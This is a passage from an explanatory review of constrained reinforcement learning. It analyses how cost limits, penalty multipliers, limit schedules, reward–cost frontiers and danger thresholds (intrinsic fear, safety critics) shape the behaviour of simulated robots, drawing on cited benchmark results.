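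For neural networks, Paternain and colleagues prove only that the gap is small if the network can closely imitate any policy. They acknowledge that most networks in use can't, because they output only the mean, and sometimes the spread, of a distribution over actions. If that distribution is a single bell curve, a robot that should steer left around a hazard half the time and right the other half has to commit to one side or risk driving into the hazard. In their test, an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding an unsafe bridge with 99% probability. The gap nearly disappeared when they solved each penalised problem exactly, and shrank more slowly when they took one learning step per round. With a very coarse policy, the agent couldn't learn the task.

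A bigger limitation is that the theorem gives the best value but not the policy that achieves it. At λ = 0.1, the safe route, the risky route and every mixture of the two score exactly 7.5. Only the even mixture meets the limit and also has a return of 7.5, and the penalised score can't distinguish it from the others. The same four researchers make this point in a later paper, *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021), where they show that one can't stop the updates at some round and claim that the current policy is close to the best one. In their example, an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in a third region, and no fixed set of weights produces a policy that does this.

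Their solution is to give the policy λ as an input and keep updating λ throughout deployment. They prove that the long-run average cost then meets the limit with probability 1, and that the return falls short of the best by at most ηB²/2, where B is the largest possible distance between cost and limit in a single step. If each episode of the two-route task counts as one step, this bound is 0.0016 × 25² / 2 = 0.5.

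The guarantee holds only if someone measures the quantity being limited while the robot is in service. It also means a run of safe trips lowers the penalty until the robot takes a risky one, which would be acceptable for fuel but hard to defend for collisions.

### Why agents use up the whole allowance

Suppose the limit in the two-route example were 60. Both routes would be within it, so λ would stay at zero and cost would not influence training. The robot would take the risky route even if that route's return were only 5.01, a gain of 0.01 in exchange for 50 unsafe steps.

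The effect is similar when the limit does bind, because λ starts to fall as soon as cost drops below d and keeps falling until taking more risk earns the agent more reward after the penalty. Stooke and colleagues call the limit a "setpoint", a value for the system to maintain, like the temperature set on a thermostat. People in the field often call the result saturation.

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*, ran the PID version on six Safety Gym tasks with a limit of 25. Its final cost was between 22.7 and 25.6 on five of them, and 19.4 on the sixth. Over all of training, five of the six agents spent between 2.3% and 2.6% of their steps in violation, and the limit allows 2.5%.

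This saturation is useful in a benchmark. If two training methods both end with a cost of about 25, their returns can be compared directly, whereas an agent with a lower return and a cost of 10 may be a weaker learner or just a more cautious one. Saturation is also harmless where lowering the cost further doesn't improve safety, as may be true of a motor that runs well below its rated temperature.

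If collisions increase its reward at all, an agent will cause as many as the limit permits, which is a problem when every collision does damage. Training the agent right up to the limit also leaves no margin for error. If the simulator counts 10% fewer violations than would occur on a factory floor, an agent trained to exactly 25 violations will commit nearly 28 there.

Setting d below the acceptable level restores the margin. Another option is to keep λ from falling below some small positive value, so that every unsafe step carries a penalty. With a floor of 0.001, the robot in the example with a limit of 60 would gain 0.01 from the risky route but lose 0.05 in penalties, so it would stay on the safe one. The designer must again guess a penalty, but a guess that is too low matters less because the limit still applies.

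### Tightening the limit during training

Several methods change the limit from round to round during training and fix only its final value. Whether the limit should start loose or strict depends mainly on whether violations during training hurt anyone.

Zhang and Guo (2025), in *Safety Modulation*, start loose. Their limit in epoch e, a batch of 30,000 training steps, is

d′ = (k − (k − 1) · min(e, E)/E) · d

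With k = 2, E = 50 and d = 25, the limit starts at 50, falls by half a unit per epoch, and stays at 25 from epoch 50 on. The paper gives two reasons for starting with a looser limit. The first is that the method relies on a second network to predict future cost, and early in training its predictions are poor enough to penalise harmless actions. The second is that the agent should explore before it becomes cautious, because an agent that settles early into safe behaviour may never learn the task.

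The method has no multiplier. It multiplies each reward by a weight that depends on the episode's predicted total cost, C. At a limit of 25 the weight is very nearly

1 − 3^(C − 25)

The reward term is 0.996 at a predicted cost of 20, 0.67 at 24, zero at the limit of 25 and −2 at 26. The agent therefore loses almost no reward until its predicted cost is within one or two units of the limit, so the reward saturates by design.

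Zhang and Guo report final costs "very close to the cost threshold" on six Safety Gym tasks, though they show them only as curves. When they removed the schedule and kept the limit at 25 throughout, the main effect was on the return. On the easier of two tasks, the agent only learned more slowly at first, while on the harder one its return was much lower and varied more between runs. These are averages of three runs, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The looser limit allows a modest increase in unsafe steps. If episodes run their full 1,000 steps, the increase is about 19,000 over ten million steps, compared with the 250,000 unsafe steps that a constant limit of 25 would allow.

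*Relaxed Exploration Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Shperberg, Liu and Stone, 2024) studies such schedules more systematically and calls them CLiC, for cost-limit curriculum. A small grid world shows why the limit starts loose. The agent has to cross five tiles of cold river to reach its goal, and may spend at most five steps in the water. Only one path works. Agents trained at the final limit from the start, with either CPO or PPO-Lagrangian, ended up standing still. When the limit started higher and gradually came down, both methods found the path.

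The result was reversed on a second map, where the agent could walk around the river and the final limit was one river tile for all agents. Agents trained with a constant limit learned to walk around, but those that began with a looser limit learned to wade through and were still wading when the limit reached one tile. A loose starting limit can therefore leave an agent with a habit that the final limit doesn't correct.

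Shperberg and colleagues address this with a dynamic schedule. It waits until the agent's return and cost have each changed by no more than 10% between two successive windows of episodes. If the agent then meets the current limit, the schedule lowers it. If the agent has settled above the limit, the schedule adds noise to the agent's actions to push it out of that behavior. With this schedule, the agent found the right path on the second map too.

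They then tested four schedules on three crowded Safety Gym tasks with a simulated car. Each schedule lowered the limit over the first 95% of training and applied the final limit for the last 5%. For comparison, the second column below shows the limit each fixed schedule would set halfway through a descent from 50 to 25.

| Schedule | Limit at the halfway point | Return gain with PPO-Lagrangian | Return gain with CPO | Extra cost during training |
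|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 34.4 | 10–300% | 3–30% | lowest |
| Linear | 37.5 | 20–600% | 5–60% | second lowest |
| Cosine | 42.7 | 20–400% | 10–40% | highest of the fixed schedules |
| Dynamic | varies with the agent | 40–900% | 15–80% | about the same as linear |

Gains as large as 900% usually mean that the original return was tiny, so the CPO column is probably a better guide to what a schedule adds to an agent that already performs reasonably. At the end of training, the PPO-Lagrangian agents met the final limit with every schedule, while the CPO agents broke it both with and without a schedule. A schedule can help an agent find a better policy, but it doesn't make an unreliable method keep to the limit.

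One advantage of the fixed schedules over the dynamic one is that a designer can calculate the permitted cost in advance. A linear descent from 50 to 25 over training permits an average of 37.5 per episode, 50% more than a constant limit of 25. For CPO, Shperberg and colleagues turn this into a bound on the total cost of training by adding an allowance for the method's errors. Someone training on a physical robot could start from the total damage they can accept and calculate the loosest starting limit that stays within it.

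### Starting strict and loosening

Sootla and colleagues instead start with a strict limit and relax it, because they want fewer violations during training itself. They had noticed that lower limits produced smaller bursts of cost early in training, and they suspect that agents learn to avoid the most dangerous actions first. On Safety Gym, their method, Simmer, raises the limit from 10 to 25 in steps of 5.

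Simmer cut the share of unsafe steps over all of training by 22% to 30% on the six tasks, compared with the same PID method at a constant limit of 25 per thousand steps. On PointGoal1, for example, the share fell from 2.5% to 1.8%. Most of this reduction follows from the schedule. If the agent spent equal time at limits of 10, 15, 20 and 25 and just reached each one, it would average 17.5 unsafe steps per thousand, or 1.75%.

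Safety differed little at the end of training. Simmer's final costs were between 24.4 and 26.0 on five tasks and 17.6 on the sixth. Three were slightly over 25, but by much less than costs usually vary between epochs. Returns were also similar on most tasks, with the largest drop on CarGoal1, from 27.5 to 24.0.

Before starting with a strict limit, a designer needs some evidence that the agent can do the task at that limit. Sootla and colleagues assume that it can at every limit on the schedule, including the first, and the robots in these Safety Gym tasks can reach some goals with a cost of 10. That assumption can fail in the river example, where a strict limit stopped the agents from learning anything. On the first river map, an agent with a limit below five tiles can't reach the goal at all, so a strict start would teach it only to stay where it is.

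Sootla and colleagues also built two versions that adjust the limit automatically, tightening it when the agent exceeds it and loosening it when the agent is well within it. They tested these on a swinging pendulum with a limit that applied to every episode. Fewer episodes broke the limit, but a burst of violations still occurred at the start, which they consider unavoidable for an agent that begins with no knowledge of its surroundings.

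A schedule was hardly necessary for the pendulum when the limit applied to the average cost. Once the policy received its remaining allowance as an input, in the form of the running balance that Wachi and colleagues describe, its average cost almost never exceeded the limit.

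## How behaviour changes as the limit is tightened or loosened

Anyone who has to justify a cost limit of 25 needs to know whether a limit of 20 would have halved the return or made no difference. Training an agent only at 25 doesn't show this, so they need the reward–cost frontier, the curve of the highest return achievable at each level of cost.

For the two-route robot, the frontier is the straight line between the safe route and the risky one. The risky route returns 5 more for 50 more unsafe steps, so the slope is 5/50 = 0.1, which is the return the designer gives up by lowering d by one. λ settled around the same value during training because, at λ = 0.1, the penalty for the 50 extra unsafe steps cancels the extra return of 5, making the two routes equally good. On a harder task, the frontier is usually curved, and nobody knows it in advance.

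### Measuring the frontier on eight tasks

In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) measured the frontier on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks. Four are navigation tasks for a small robot (Circle, Goal, Button and Push). In the other four, a simulated robot (Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah or Ant) runs as fast as it can under a speed limit. The researchers switched off the automatic adjustment of λ and trained ten agents, each from a different random seed, at each of 25 fixed values between 0.1 and 10. A higher λ should make an agent more cautious, so each value gives a different point on the frontier. They averaged return and cost over the last 5% of training and drew a smoothed curve through the results.

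They also trained agents at two cost limits per task, with λ either fixed at the value the curve implied for that limit, adjusted by the standard rule, or adjusted by the PID rule without its derivative term. The study took 2,480 runs of 35 million steps each, or about 57,000 core-hours. Spoor and colleagues complain that people often pick a cost limit arbitrarily, but the amount of computing this study needed makes that practice understandable.

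The curves have very different shapes. On Circle, Spoor and colleagues describe the curve as steep below a cost of about 20 and nearly flat above it. On Button, the slope is roughly the same everywhere. On Hopper, the curve is steep up to a cost of about 25, flatter up to about 300, and then steep again.

In Circle, allowing 100 unsafe steps instead of 20 adds almost no return, so a designer could rule out high limits without knowing how harmful an unsafe step is. In Button, each additional unsafe step adds about as much return as the one before, so the choice between 20 and 100 depends entirely on how harmful those steps are, which more training runs cannot determine.

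The Hopper curve can't be the true frontier. Before each episode, the designer could toss a coin to choose between a policy from the start of the flat stretch and one from the far end of the curve. The average results would lie on the straight line between the two, above the curve's sagging middle. A true frontier can therefore never get steeper as cost rises. Spoor and colleagues plotted the best results that one training method, PPO, found with each fixed λ, which may be worse than the best possible. They also tried a second method, SAC, on Circle, with 15 values of λ and five seeds each, and its curve was worse than PPO's.

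Slopes are also hard to compare between tasks. Spoor and colleagues find steeper curves on the running tasks than on the navigation tasks and conclude that the running tasks' limits are more restrictive, though they attribute the difference to the scale of the returns and costs. Returns on the running tasks are in the thousands. Multiplying every reward by 100 would make any curve 100 times steeper without changing the best policy at any limit, so the percentage of return lost is a more reliable comparison.

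### What a looser limit bought

Spoor and colleagues trained agents at actual limits, so their results show what a designer would have got. The table gives the agents' average results under the standard rule for λ, with the cost in brackets. It also lists the limits that Spoor and colleagues recommend for future tests.

| Task | Limits tried | Return (cost) at the tighter limit | Return (cost) at the looser limit | Recommended limits |
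|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 10 and 25 | 42.4 (9.6) | 41.8 (19.9) | 20, 150 |
| Goal | 10 and 25 | 6.6 (9.1) | 22.8 (25.5) | 15, 40 |
| Button | 10 and 25 | 0.5 (7.8) | 5.6 (26.7) | 50, 150 |
| Push | 10 and 25 | 0.6 (8.9) | 4.4 (25.4) | 10, 50 |
| Hopper | 25 and 400 | 1,683 (24.5) | 1,683 (357.8) | 5, 200, 400 |
| Walker2d | 25 and 400 | 3,128 (22.6) | 3,400 (381.7) | 5, 400 |
| HalfCheetah | 25 and 400 | 2,746 (22.3) | 2,940 (315.4) | 5, 400 |
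| Ant | 25 and 400 | 3,387 (27.8) | 2,727 (323.5) | 5, 400 |

On Goal, raising the limit from 10 to 25 unsafe steps more than tripled the return, from 6.62 to 22.83, a gain of about 1.1 for each extra unsafe step allowed. The agents slightly exceeded the looser limit, averaging 25.52 unsafe steps, and neither of the other two ways of setting λ met it.

On Hopper, loosening the limit raised the return only from 1,682.5 to 1,682.9, while the cost rose by more than 300. This was the worst case of agents' tendency to use up the whole allowance. A designer who had seen only the result at 400 would have had no reason to suspect that a tighter limit gave almost the same return. On Walker2d and HalfCheetah, returns were 9% and 7% higher under the looser limit, but costs were 17 and 14 times as high.

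The Ant agent's return was about a fifth lower with a limit of 400 than with a limit of 25. Loosening the limit can't lower the best possible return, because every policy that meets the limit of 25 also meets the limit of 400. Something must have gone wrong in training, and the designer would do better to use the agent trained with the stricter limit.

The results also suggest that the steep part of the Circle curve is much closer to zero than 20. Three of the nine combinations of task, limit and method with the lowest costs would normally be suspect as evidence, but on Circle alone, three groups of agents had average costs between 3.9 and 4.8 and returned between 41 and 45. The best group on that task returned 46 at a cost of 23. Taken literally, the description of the curve implies a much bigger drop in return.

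### How the limit changes which method wins

Spoor and colleagues define the best method as the one with the highest return among those that met the limit on average. On the four navigation tasks, the standard rule was best on three at a limit of 10, and the PID rule was best on three at a limit of 25. Across all eight tasks, only Walker2d had the same best method at both limits. When a researcher tests at a single limit, the choice of limit therefore partly determines which method comes out best.

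The return has to be reported alongside the cost, as the PID rule's result on Goal shows. At a limit of 10, its return was 22.3, more than three times the standard rule's, but its average cost was 27.5, far above the limit.

Individual runs also differed widely. On HalfCheetah with a limit of 400, the fixed multiplier was the best method, with an average cost of 284 and a standard deviation of 428 across ten runs. Costs between 0 and 400 with that average couldn't have a standard deviation above about 190, so some runs must have gone far over the limit. A designer who trains one agent gets the result of a single run, not the average. Spoor and colleagues ask whether people should train to a stricter limit than the one they need, but don't test this.

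The recommended limits include at least one value from a steep part of each curve and one from a flatter part. This helps when comparing methods, because a method that does well where safety takes away little reward may do badly where it takes away a lot. The limits don't reflect how much harm is acceptable, and 150 unsafe steps per episode would not be a reasonable safety standard for a robot that presses buttons. The table also shows that the same limit can be strict on one task and loose on another. The benchmarks' usual 25 lies between the two recommended values on Goal, below both on Button, and near the strict end on the running tasks.

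### One limit for six tasks

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) is mainly about learning what counts as unsafe from people's comparisons of episodes, but it also tests a shared limit. For the main experiments, the researchers chose a separate limit for each of six Safety-Gymnasium tasks. In an appendix, they repeated the comparison with a limit of 20 for every task. These are the returns for PPO-Lagrangian, which received the true cost.

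| Task | Separate limit | Return at that limit | Return at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5 | 2,619 | 2,803 |
| Walker2d | 5 | 3,057 | 3,075 |
| Humanoid | 5 | 5,876 | 6,248 |
| Goal | 20 | 23.50 | 23.50 |
| Push | 35 | 4.77 | 1.81 |
| Button | 40 | 8.96 | 2.62 |

Making the limit four times as loose raised the running robots' return by at most 7%. On Push and Button, the stricter limit cut the return by 62% and 71%, respectively. The other three methods in the comparison, which had to infer the cost from feedback, also had lower returns on both tasks under the stricter limit.

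Li and colleagues conclude that the shared limit made the methods' capabilities "indistinguishable" on Push and Button. This is largely true of return. On Push, three of the four methods had returns between 1.77 and 1.90, whereas at the separate limit they had ranged from 3.20 to 4.77. But the methods still differed in cost. Of those three, PPO-BT, a standard preference-learning method, had a cost of 28.2 against the limit of 20, while the other two were within one unit of the limit. Li and colleagues also don't report the spread between runs for this experiment, so the small differences in return are hard to interpret.

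They defend separate limits by arguing that a limit should be neither too loose nor too tight for its task, so that the evaluation stays informative. That is a good reason in a benchmark, but it would be strange as a safety policy. It allows the button-pressing robot twice as much cost as the goal-seeking one because its job is harder. If the unsafe events do the same damage in both tasks, the harder job doesn't make them more acceptable.

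### When a looser limit doesn't help

In *OmniPiano*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) varied the limit on a task in which four simulated robot hands play "The Great Gate of Kiev" from *Pictures at an Exhibition* on the piano. The cost at each step was the amount by which the hands' total power exceeded a threshold. The limits were 4.32, 14.4, 43.2 and 144 per episode, which allow an average excess of 0.006, 0.02, 0.06 and 0.2 per step over the piece's 720 steps. They trained two methods, CPO and CUP, for five million steps with three seeds per limit. Besides the reward, they measured accuracy with the F1 score, which falls when the hands press wrong keys or miss right ones.

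With CPO, the two stricter limits gave lower reward and accuracy than the two looser ones, as expected. With CUP, looser limits didn't consistently help, and the loosest gave the lowest final accuracy. As with Ant, this can't be a property of the best policy, so it comes from the training or from chance, and three seeds are too few to tell which. Both methods finished above the strictest limit. A policy that barely moved the hands would presumably have met that limit by staying under the power threshold, but it would have played very little.

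The loss in performance also depended on which hazard the limit covered. In other OmniPiano tasks, the limit applied to the number of finger joints outside a permitted range. CPO and a method called OnCRPO reduced these violations without losing reward or accuracy compared with an agent that had no limit. Under power limits, reward and accuracy fell. A likely reason is that a hand can reach the same key in several postures, but it can't press keys without using power.

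In *Human-aligned Safe Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Dense Traffic*, Li, Yuan and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated car to merge from a ramp into a busy motorway. The cost covered collisions, predicted dangers such as running out of road, and unexpected manoeuvres. They tested cost limits of 0.1, 0.05, 0.01 and 0.001, using five seeds for each. The limit strongly affected the average cost but changed the reward only slightly. Larger limits made training less stable, and smaller ones slowed it down. A limit of 0.01 gave the best results on both reward and cost.

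The paper concludes that a designer can tune the limit for safety without affecting the reward. This may be true of the car in the study, but the set-up makes it unusually likely. The reward already includes a term for safety, so an agent that ignored the cost would still have a reason to avoid crashing. The car also has a shield that replaces dangerous manoeuvres before the car carries them out. In a separate comparison in medium traffic, adding the shield cut the average cost from 0.13 to 0.02. With so much of the danger already gone, there was little safety left to gain by giving up speed.

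The flat frontier also weakens the case for another part of their design. They want to set the limit between 0 and 0.1 based on traffic density and the passenger's appetite for risk, so that an aggressive passenger gets a looser limit. But if a limit of 0.01 gives both the best reward and the lowest cost, a looser limit gives the aggressive passenger a more dangerous ride with no gain in measured reward.

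### Why a strict limit can give a low return

A low return under a strict limit may mean that no good policy exists within it. It may also mean that a good policy exists but the training method can't find it, or that the penalty suppressed exploration before the agent had learnt the task. The designer has to choose between a looser limit and a less useful agent only in the first case. In the other two, a designer who raises the limit accepts more danger to make up for a fault in the training.

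Sometimes a designer can show that no good policy exists. On Shperberg and colleagues' first river map, for instance, no agent with a limit below five tiles can reach the goal. For small problems, the linear programme described earlier gives the best return at any limit. Nobody can compute the best return for a neural network controlling a simulated robot, but there is an easy way to show that a better policy exists than the one training produced.

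It works on any task where a parked robot earns nothing and costs nothing. Suppose a trained policy has a return of R and a cost of C, and the designer wants a lower cost d. Before each episode, the robot could toss a biased coin and either follow that policy or stay parked. If it follows the policy in a fraction d/C of episodes, its average cost is d and its average return is

R × d/C

An agent trained at a stricter limit should do at least as well as a mix of parking and a policy trained at a looser limit. On Push, the PID agents that Spoor and colleagues trained at a limit of 25 had a return of 5.49 and a cost of 20.4. Keeping the robot parked slightly more than half the time would lower the cost to 8.9 and the return to about 2.4. The agents trained with the standard rule at a limit of 10 also had a cost of 8.9, but their return was 0.59, about a quarter of that.

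The same calculation casts doubt on whether the limit caused the collapse that Li, Ruan and Geng report. Their PPO-Lagrangian agent for Push had a return of 4.77 at a cost of 36.2, and mixing it with a parked agent would give 2.6 at a cost of 19.8. The agent they trained with a limit of 20 had the same cost but a return of only 1.81. The PID agents of Spoor and colleagues did far better than either, with a return of 5.49 at a cost of 20.4. If the two papers used the same version of Push, a limit of 20 isn't too strict for the task, and much of the collapse came from the training.

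The coin toss needs no new training runs, and it can keep a designer from raising a limit for the wrong reason. It isn't a serious proposal for a working robot, though, and it fails where stopping is dangerous, as it is for a car at the end of a ramp.

A low return at a strict limit doesn't show whether the training method was weak or the penalty suppressed exploration. To find out, the designer can keep the final limit the same and loosen the limit earlier in training. On the river map, a looser starting limit was enough for the agents to find the path. A designer could also take an agent that already does the task at a loose limit and continue training it at the strict one. If it ends up with a higher return than an agent trained at the strict limit from the beginning, the early penalty probably suppressed exploration. If it doesn't, the obvious next step is to try another training method.

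Some of the steepness at the low-cost end of the measured frontiers may come from agents that never learnt the task. Spoor and colleagues held the multiplier λ fixed from the first step of training, and for Goal at a limit of 10 they used λ = 4.67. They had rescaled the updates so that at λ = 1 the cost influences the policy as strongly as the reward. At 4.67 the cost has nearly five times as much influence as the reward, even before the robot has learnt to reach a goal. Spoor and colleagues warn that a steep slope shows how restrictive a limit is, not how hard the task is to learn, but fixed multipliers can't fully separate the two.

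### Choosing the limit after training

Measuring one of these curves takes 250 training runs, or nearly 6,000 core-hours at the rate Spoor and colleagues report. Alternatively, a designer can train one system that accepts the limit as an input, then compare its behaviour at limits of 10, 25 and 50 before choosing one.

Constraint-adaptive policy switching (CAPS) lets the designer wait until the agent is in use to set the cost limit. It uses a fixed collection of recorded episodes to train several policies that weigh reward against cost differently, and to estimate the future reward and cost of following each one. At each step, CAPS rules out the policies whose predicted cost would exceed what remains of the limit, then follows whichever of the others has the highest predicted reward.

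With the two-route robot and one policy for each route, CAPS would take the safe route at a limit of 25 or even 49, because the risky route has a predicted cost of 50. At a limit of 50 it would switch, and the return would jump from 5 to 10. At a limit of 25, the best policy under an average limit would take the risky route half the time, for a return of 7.5. CAPS gives up that extra return but avoids episodes with a cost of 50, which many designers would prefer. With more policies whose costs fall in between, the return would rise in smaller jumps.

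Other methods give the limit to a single network as an input. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the 2026 paper that writes the limit as κ, takes this approach. The policies of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues are similar, but their input is the multiplier λ, which the system keeps updating during use as the measured cost rises above or falls below the limit.

With a system like this, a designer who moved the limit from 25 to 400 on Hopper would see the same return and have no reason to choose 400. On Button, the return would climb steadily with the limit, and the designer would still have to decide how many unsafe steps a higher return is worth.

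A system that accepts any limit as an input won't necessarily keep to it. If the recorded episodes all cost more than 20, a limit of 5 requires behaviour that the system has never seen, and good results at 25 are weak evidence of how it will behave at 5. Each limit that people might use therefore needs its own test. The limit also becomes easier to relax later, since changing it from 25 to 40 no longer requires retraining, so whoever approves the system should approve a range of limits and record any change. CAPS can rule out a dangerous policy only if it predicts that policy's cost accurately. If it predicted a cost of 20 for the risky route, which actually costs 50, the robot would take that route under a limit of 25, and every such episode would cost twice what the designer allowed.

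## Thresholds on a learned estimate of danger

Like CAPS, the invented shield on the marked-zone robot depends on accurate predictions of danger. Engineers can sometimes calculate these predictions from a known model of the machine. Where they have no model, a network has to learn to predict danger from examples of things going wrong, and the threshold applies to the network's output. The actions that a fixed threshold allows therefore depend on how the network was trained, and can change during training.

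### Intrinsic fear and the length of the warning

Intrinsic fear, which dates from 2016, is an early example. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, added it to a deep Q-network (DQN), an agent that learns to predict the return of each action and usually picks the action with the highest prediction. They wanted to stop the agent from forgetting catastrophes it had learned to avoid. A DQN learns from a store of past, usually recent, experience. Once the agent avoids a catastrophe, examples of it drop out of the store, and after enough updates the agent gradually returns to the behaviour that caused it. A large negative reward doesn't solve this, because the examples with that reward also drop out of the store.

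Their remedy is a second network, the fear model. Whenever a catastrophe happens, the program labels the last k states before it as dangerous and the earlier states of that episode as safe. It keeps the dangerous examples in a separate store so that they never drop out, and it trains the fear model to tell the two kinds apart. The DQN then learns towards

reward + value of the best next action − λF(next state)

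where F is the fear model's output, between 0 and 1, and λ is a penalty size that the designer fixes. Nothing happens at any particular value of F, since the penalty grows smoothly with it. The threshold is in the labels instead. The number k, which Lipton and colleagues call the fear radius, determines how close to a catastrophe a state must be to count as dangerous.

They used a radius of 5 in a toy game called Adventure Seeker, where a player earns more the higher up a hill it stands but dies if it goes over the edge. Each move covers about a hundredth of the hill, so a few steps' notice is enough to turn back. They also used 5 in three Atari games, counting every lost life as a catastrophe.

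Lipton and colleagues first tried a short radius in Cart-Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. Some runs survived for millions of steps, while others had many catastrophes. In the bad runs, the fear model's output was above zero for exactly the five moves before each catastrophe, when no action could save the pole, so the agent could not learn from the penalty. In the better runs, the output was often between 0.1 and 0.5, which gave the agent a gradient to follow away from danger. Lipton and colleagues settled on a radius of 20.

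A longer radius also penalises more of what a good player does. Lipton and colleagues prove that if rewards are between 0 and 1 and the best policy is in the danger zone at most a fraction ε of the time, the penalty lowers the average reward by at most λε. In Adventure Seeker they set λ to 40, so if the best policy spends more than 2.5% of its time in the danger zone, the bound exceeds 1, the largest possible reward, and guarantees nothing. The best policy may well spend that much time there, since the player earns most by standing near the edge.

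F also overstates the chance of a catastrophe when danger is rare, although the paper describes F as that chance. The program trains the fear model on equal numbers of dangerous and safe examples, however rare danger is in play. An output of 0.5 therefore corresponds to a true chance of about 1% if 1% of the states the agent visits are dangerous, and about 0.1% if the agent improves until only 0.1% are. With an intervention threshold of 0.5, the network would block actions at lower and lower levels of risk as the agent improved.

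On Atari games, the agent with intrinsic fear generally did better than an ordinary DQN. In Asteroids, it scored more and died less. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a road, it learned to cross, while the DQN never scored within the time allowed. In Seaquest, it scored more but died about as often. Lipton and colleagues suggest that it may have been trading lives for points, which is the usual weakness of a fixed penalty.

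### Fear conditioning on a pavement

In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) set an explicit threshold on a fear signal and compared three threshold values. Their agent plays Sidewalk, a game in which it sees through a camera and must walk along a pavement to a goal. Stepping into the road ends the episode without a penalty, so the reward does not mark it as a mistake. Episodes last at most 150 steps, and the reward for reaching the goal shrinks with every step.

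The estimate of danger comes from recorded examples. The researchers collected 38 short sequences of three actions that approach the road and 38 that don't, and trained a network with a memory to tell them apart. During play, the network compares the agent's last three images with the examples and outputs the probability that they are dangerous. If the probability is above a threshold β, the program applies a penalty. The researchers trained agents with PPO for 1,000 episodes, with five runs for each setting. They also tested an older version that judges a single image and has no threshold.

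| Setting | Mean episode length | Mean fear penalty | Mean task reward | Highest task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fear signal | 115.1 ± 7.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| β = 0.25 | 128.7 ± 9.1 | −6.2 | 0.001 | 0.057 |
| β = 0.60 | 135.4 ± 10.9 | −3.6 | 0.000 | 0.026 |
| β = 0.95 | 108.0 ± 6.5 | −9.5 | 0.001 | 0.082 |
| Single image, no threshold | 60.8 ± 18.5 | −29.6 | 0.000 | 0.028 |

The middle threshold gave the longest episodes. Sanchez and colleagues expected the lowest to do so, because it penalises anything that slightly resembles walking into the road, and they report that in general it did. They explain the exception by saying that agents with the lowest threshold, β = 0.25, reached the goal more often, which ends an episode early. But the mean reward of 0.001 is too low for this to explain the gap of 6.7 steps. As they describe it, the reward for reaching the goal falls by 1/150 of its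 full value with each step, so successes shortened the average episode by only about 0.15 steps. The gap is also smaller than the spread between runs, so it may be chance.

The short episodes at β = 0.95 are harder to attribute to chance. They were over 20 steps shorter than episodes at either lower threshold, and about 7 steps shorter than those of agents with no fear signal. The paper's claim that fear conditioning extended the agent's life therefore holds for two of the three thresholds.

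Its claim that a higher threshold helps the agent solve the game has very little evidence. The mean task reward was 0.001 at both β = 0.25 and β = 0.95. Over 1,000 episodes, that is a total reward of about 1 per run, roughly what a single quick success would earn. The case for 0.95 rests on a highest reward of 0.082, against 0.057 for 0.25, and it conflicts with a later statement in the discussion that too high a threshold makes the agent find the goal less often. For comparison, the paper lists a mean reward of 0.769 for an earlier method that had good policies to copy. None of the agents with a fear signal learned the game, and the longer episodes mostly show agents staying away from the road without making progress.

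It isn't certain how β was used. The main text describes it as a threshold, but the pseudo-code in the appendix multiplies the probability by β and has no cut-off. Under the pseudo-code, 0.95 would give the heaviest penalty, but the text presents it as the most lenient setting. The penalties in the table were largest at 0.95, which fits the pseudo-code, but smallest at 0.60, which neither version explains on its own. Anyone reusing a value from this study would need to find out which version produced it.

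The network outputs how much more a sequence resembles one set of 38 examples than the other, so even if β were a threshold, it wouldn't be a level of risk. A threshold of 0.95 wouldn't mean a 95% chance of stepping into the road, and a threshold of 0.25 would penalise sequences that the network rates three times as likely to be safe as dangerous.

The worst result, which may also be the most useful, came from the single-image version without a threshold. It always applied some penalty, averaging about half a point per step. The agents could stop the penalty only by ending the episode, so they learned to walk into the road, and their episodes were about half as long as those of agents with no fear signal. A threshold at least creates a region where the penalty is zero. Sanchez and colleagues advise against using the method in critical infrastructure, because a badly set threshold could lead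 to unexpected risk-taking.

### Safety critics and the recovery threshold

A safety critic is a network that estimates how likely the agent is to break a constraint in future if it takes a given action now. It learns from the agent's experience, much as a DQN learns to predict return, and its output is closer to something a designer could set a limit on. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, define it for tasks in which a violation ends the episode:

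Q(s, a) = c + (1 − c) · γ · E[Q(s′, a′)]

Here c is 1 if the current state is a violation and 0 if it isn't, s′ and a′ are the next state and action, and γ is the discount factor. With γ = 1, Q is the probability that a violation ever happens. A smaller γ gives later violations less weight.

Recovery RL has two policies. The task policy, trained only to earn reward, proposes an action at every step. If the critic's estimate for that action is at most a threshold ε, the robot takes the action. If the estimate is higher, a recovery policy trained to minimize the estimate takes over. *MESA* (2021), which builds on the method, describes ε as a number between 0 and 1 that the user chooses according to how much risk to accept.

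That makes ε sound like a probability, but it can't be read without γ. Suppose a collision is certain in n steps under the current policies. Its value is γⁿ, so the recovery policy takes over only if γⁿ is above ε. This gives the longest warning, in steps, for a few invented settings:

| Threshold ε | γ = 0.7 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6 | 21 | 229 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 11 | 119 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 6 | 68 |

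Together, ε and γ serve the same purpose as the fear radius, and Cart-Pole shows the effect of too short a warning. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.3, the rule blocks an action with a 35% chance of a collision on the next step (0.9 × 0.35 = 0.315) but allows one that leads to a certain collision in twelve steps (0.9¹² ≈ 0.28). Allowing the second action is reasonable if the robot will have time to avoid the collision, but dangerous if it is already sliding.

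A γ close to 1 doesn't solve the problem. Thananjeyan and colleagues plotted the critic's output for their navigation tasks and found that a larger γ made the estimate rise more gradually near obstacles, which gives earlier warnings. But when γ was too large, high estimates covered so much of the space that safe states were hard to tell from unsafe ones.

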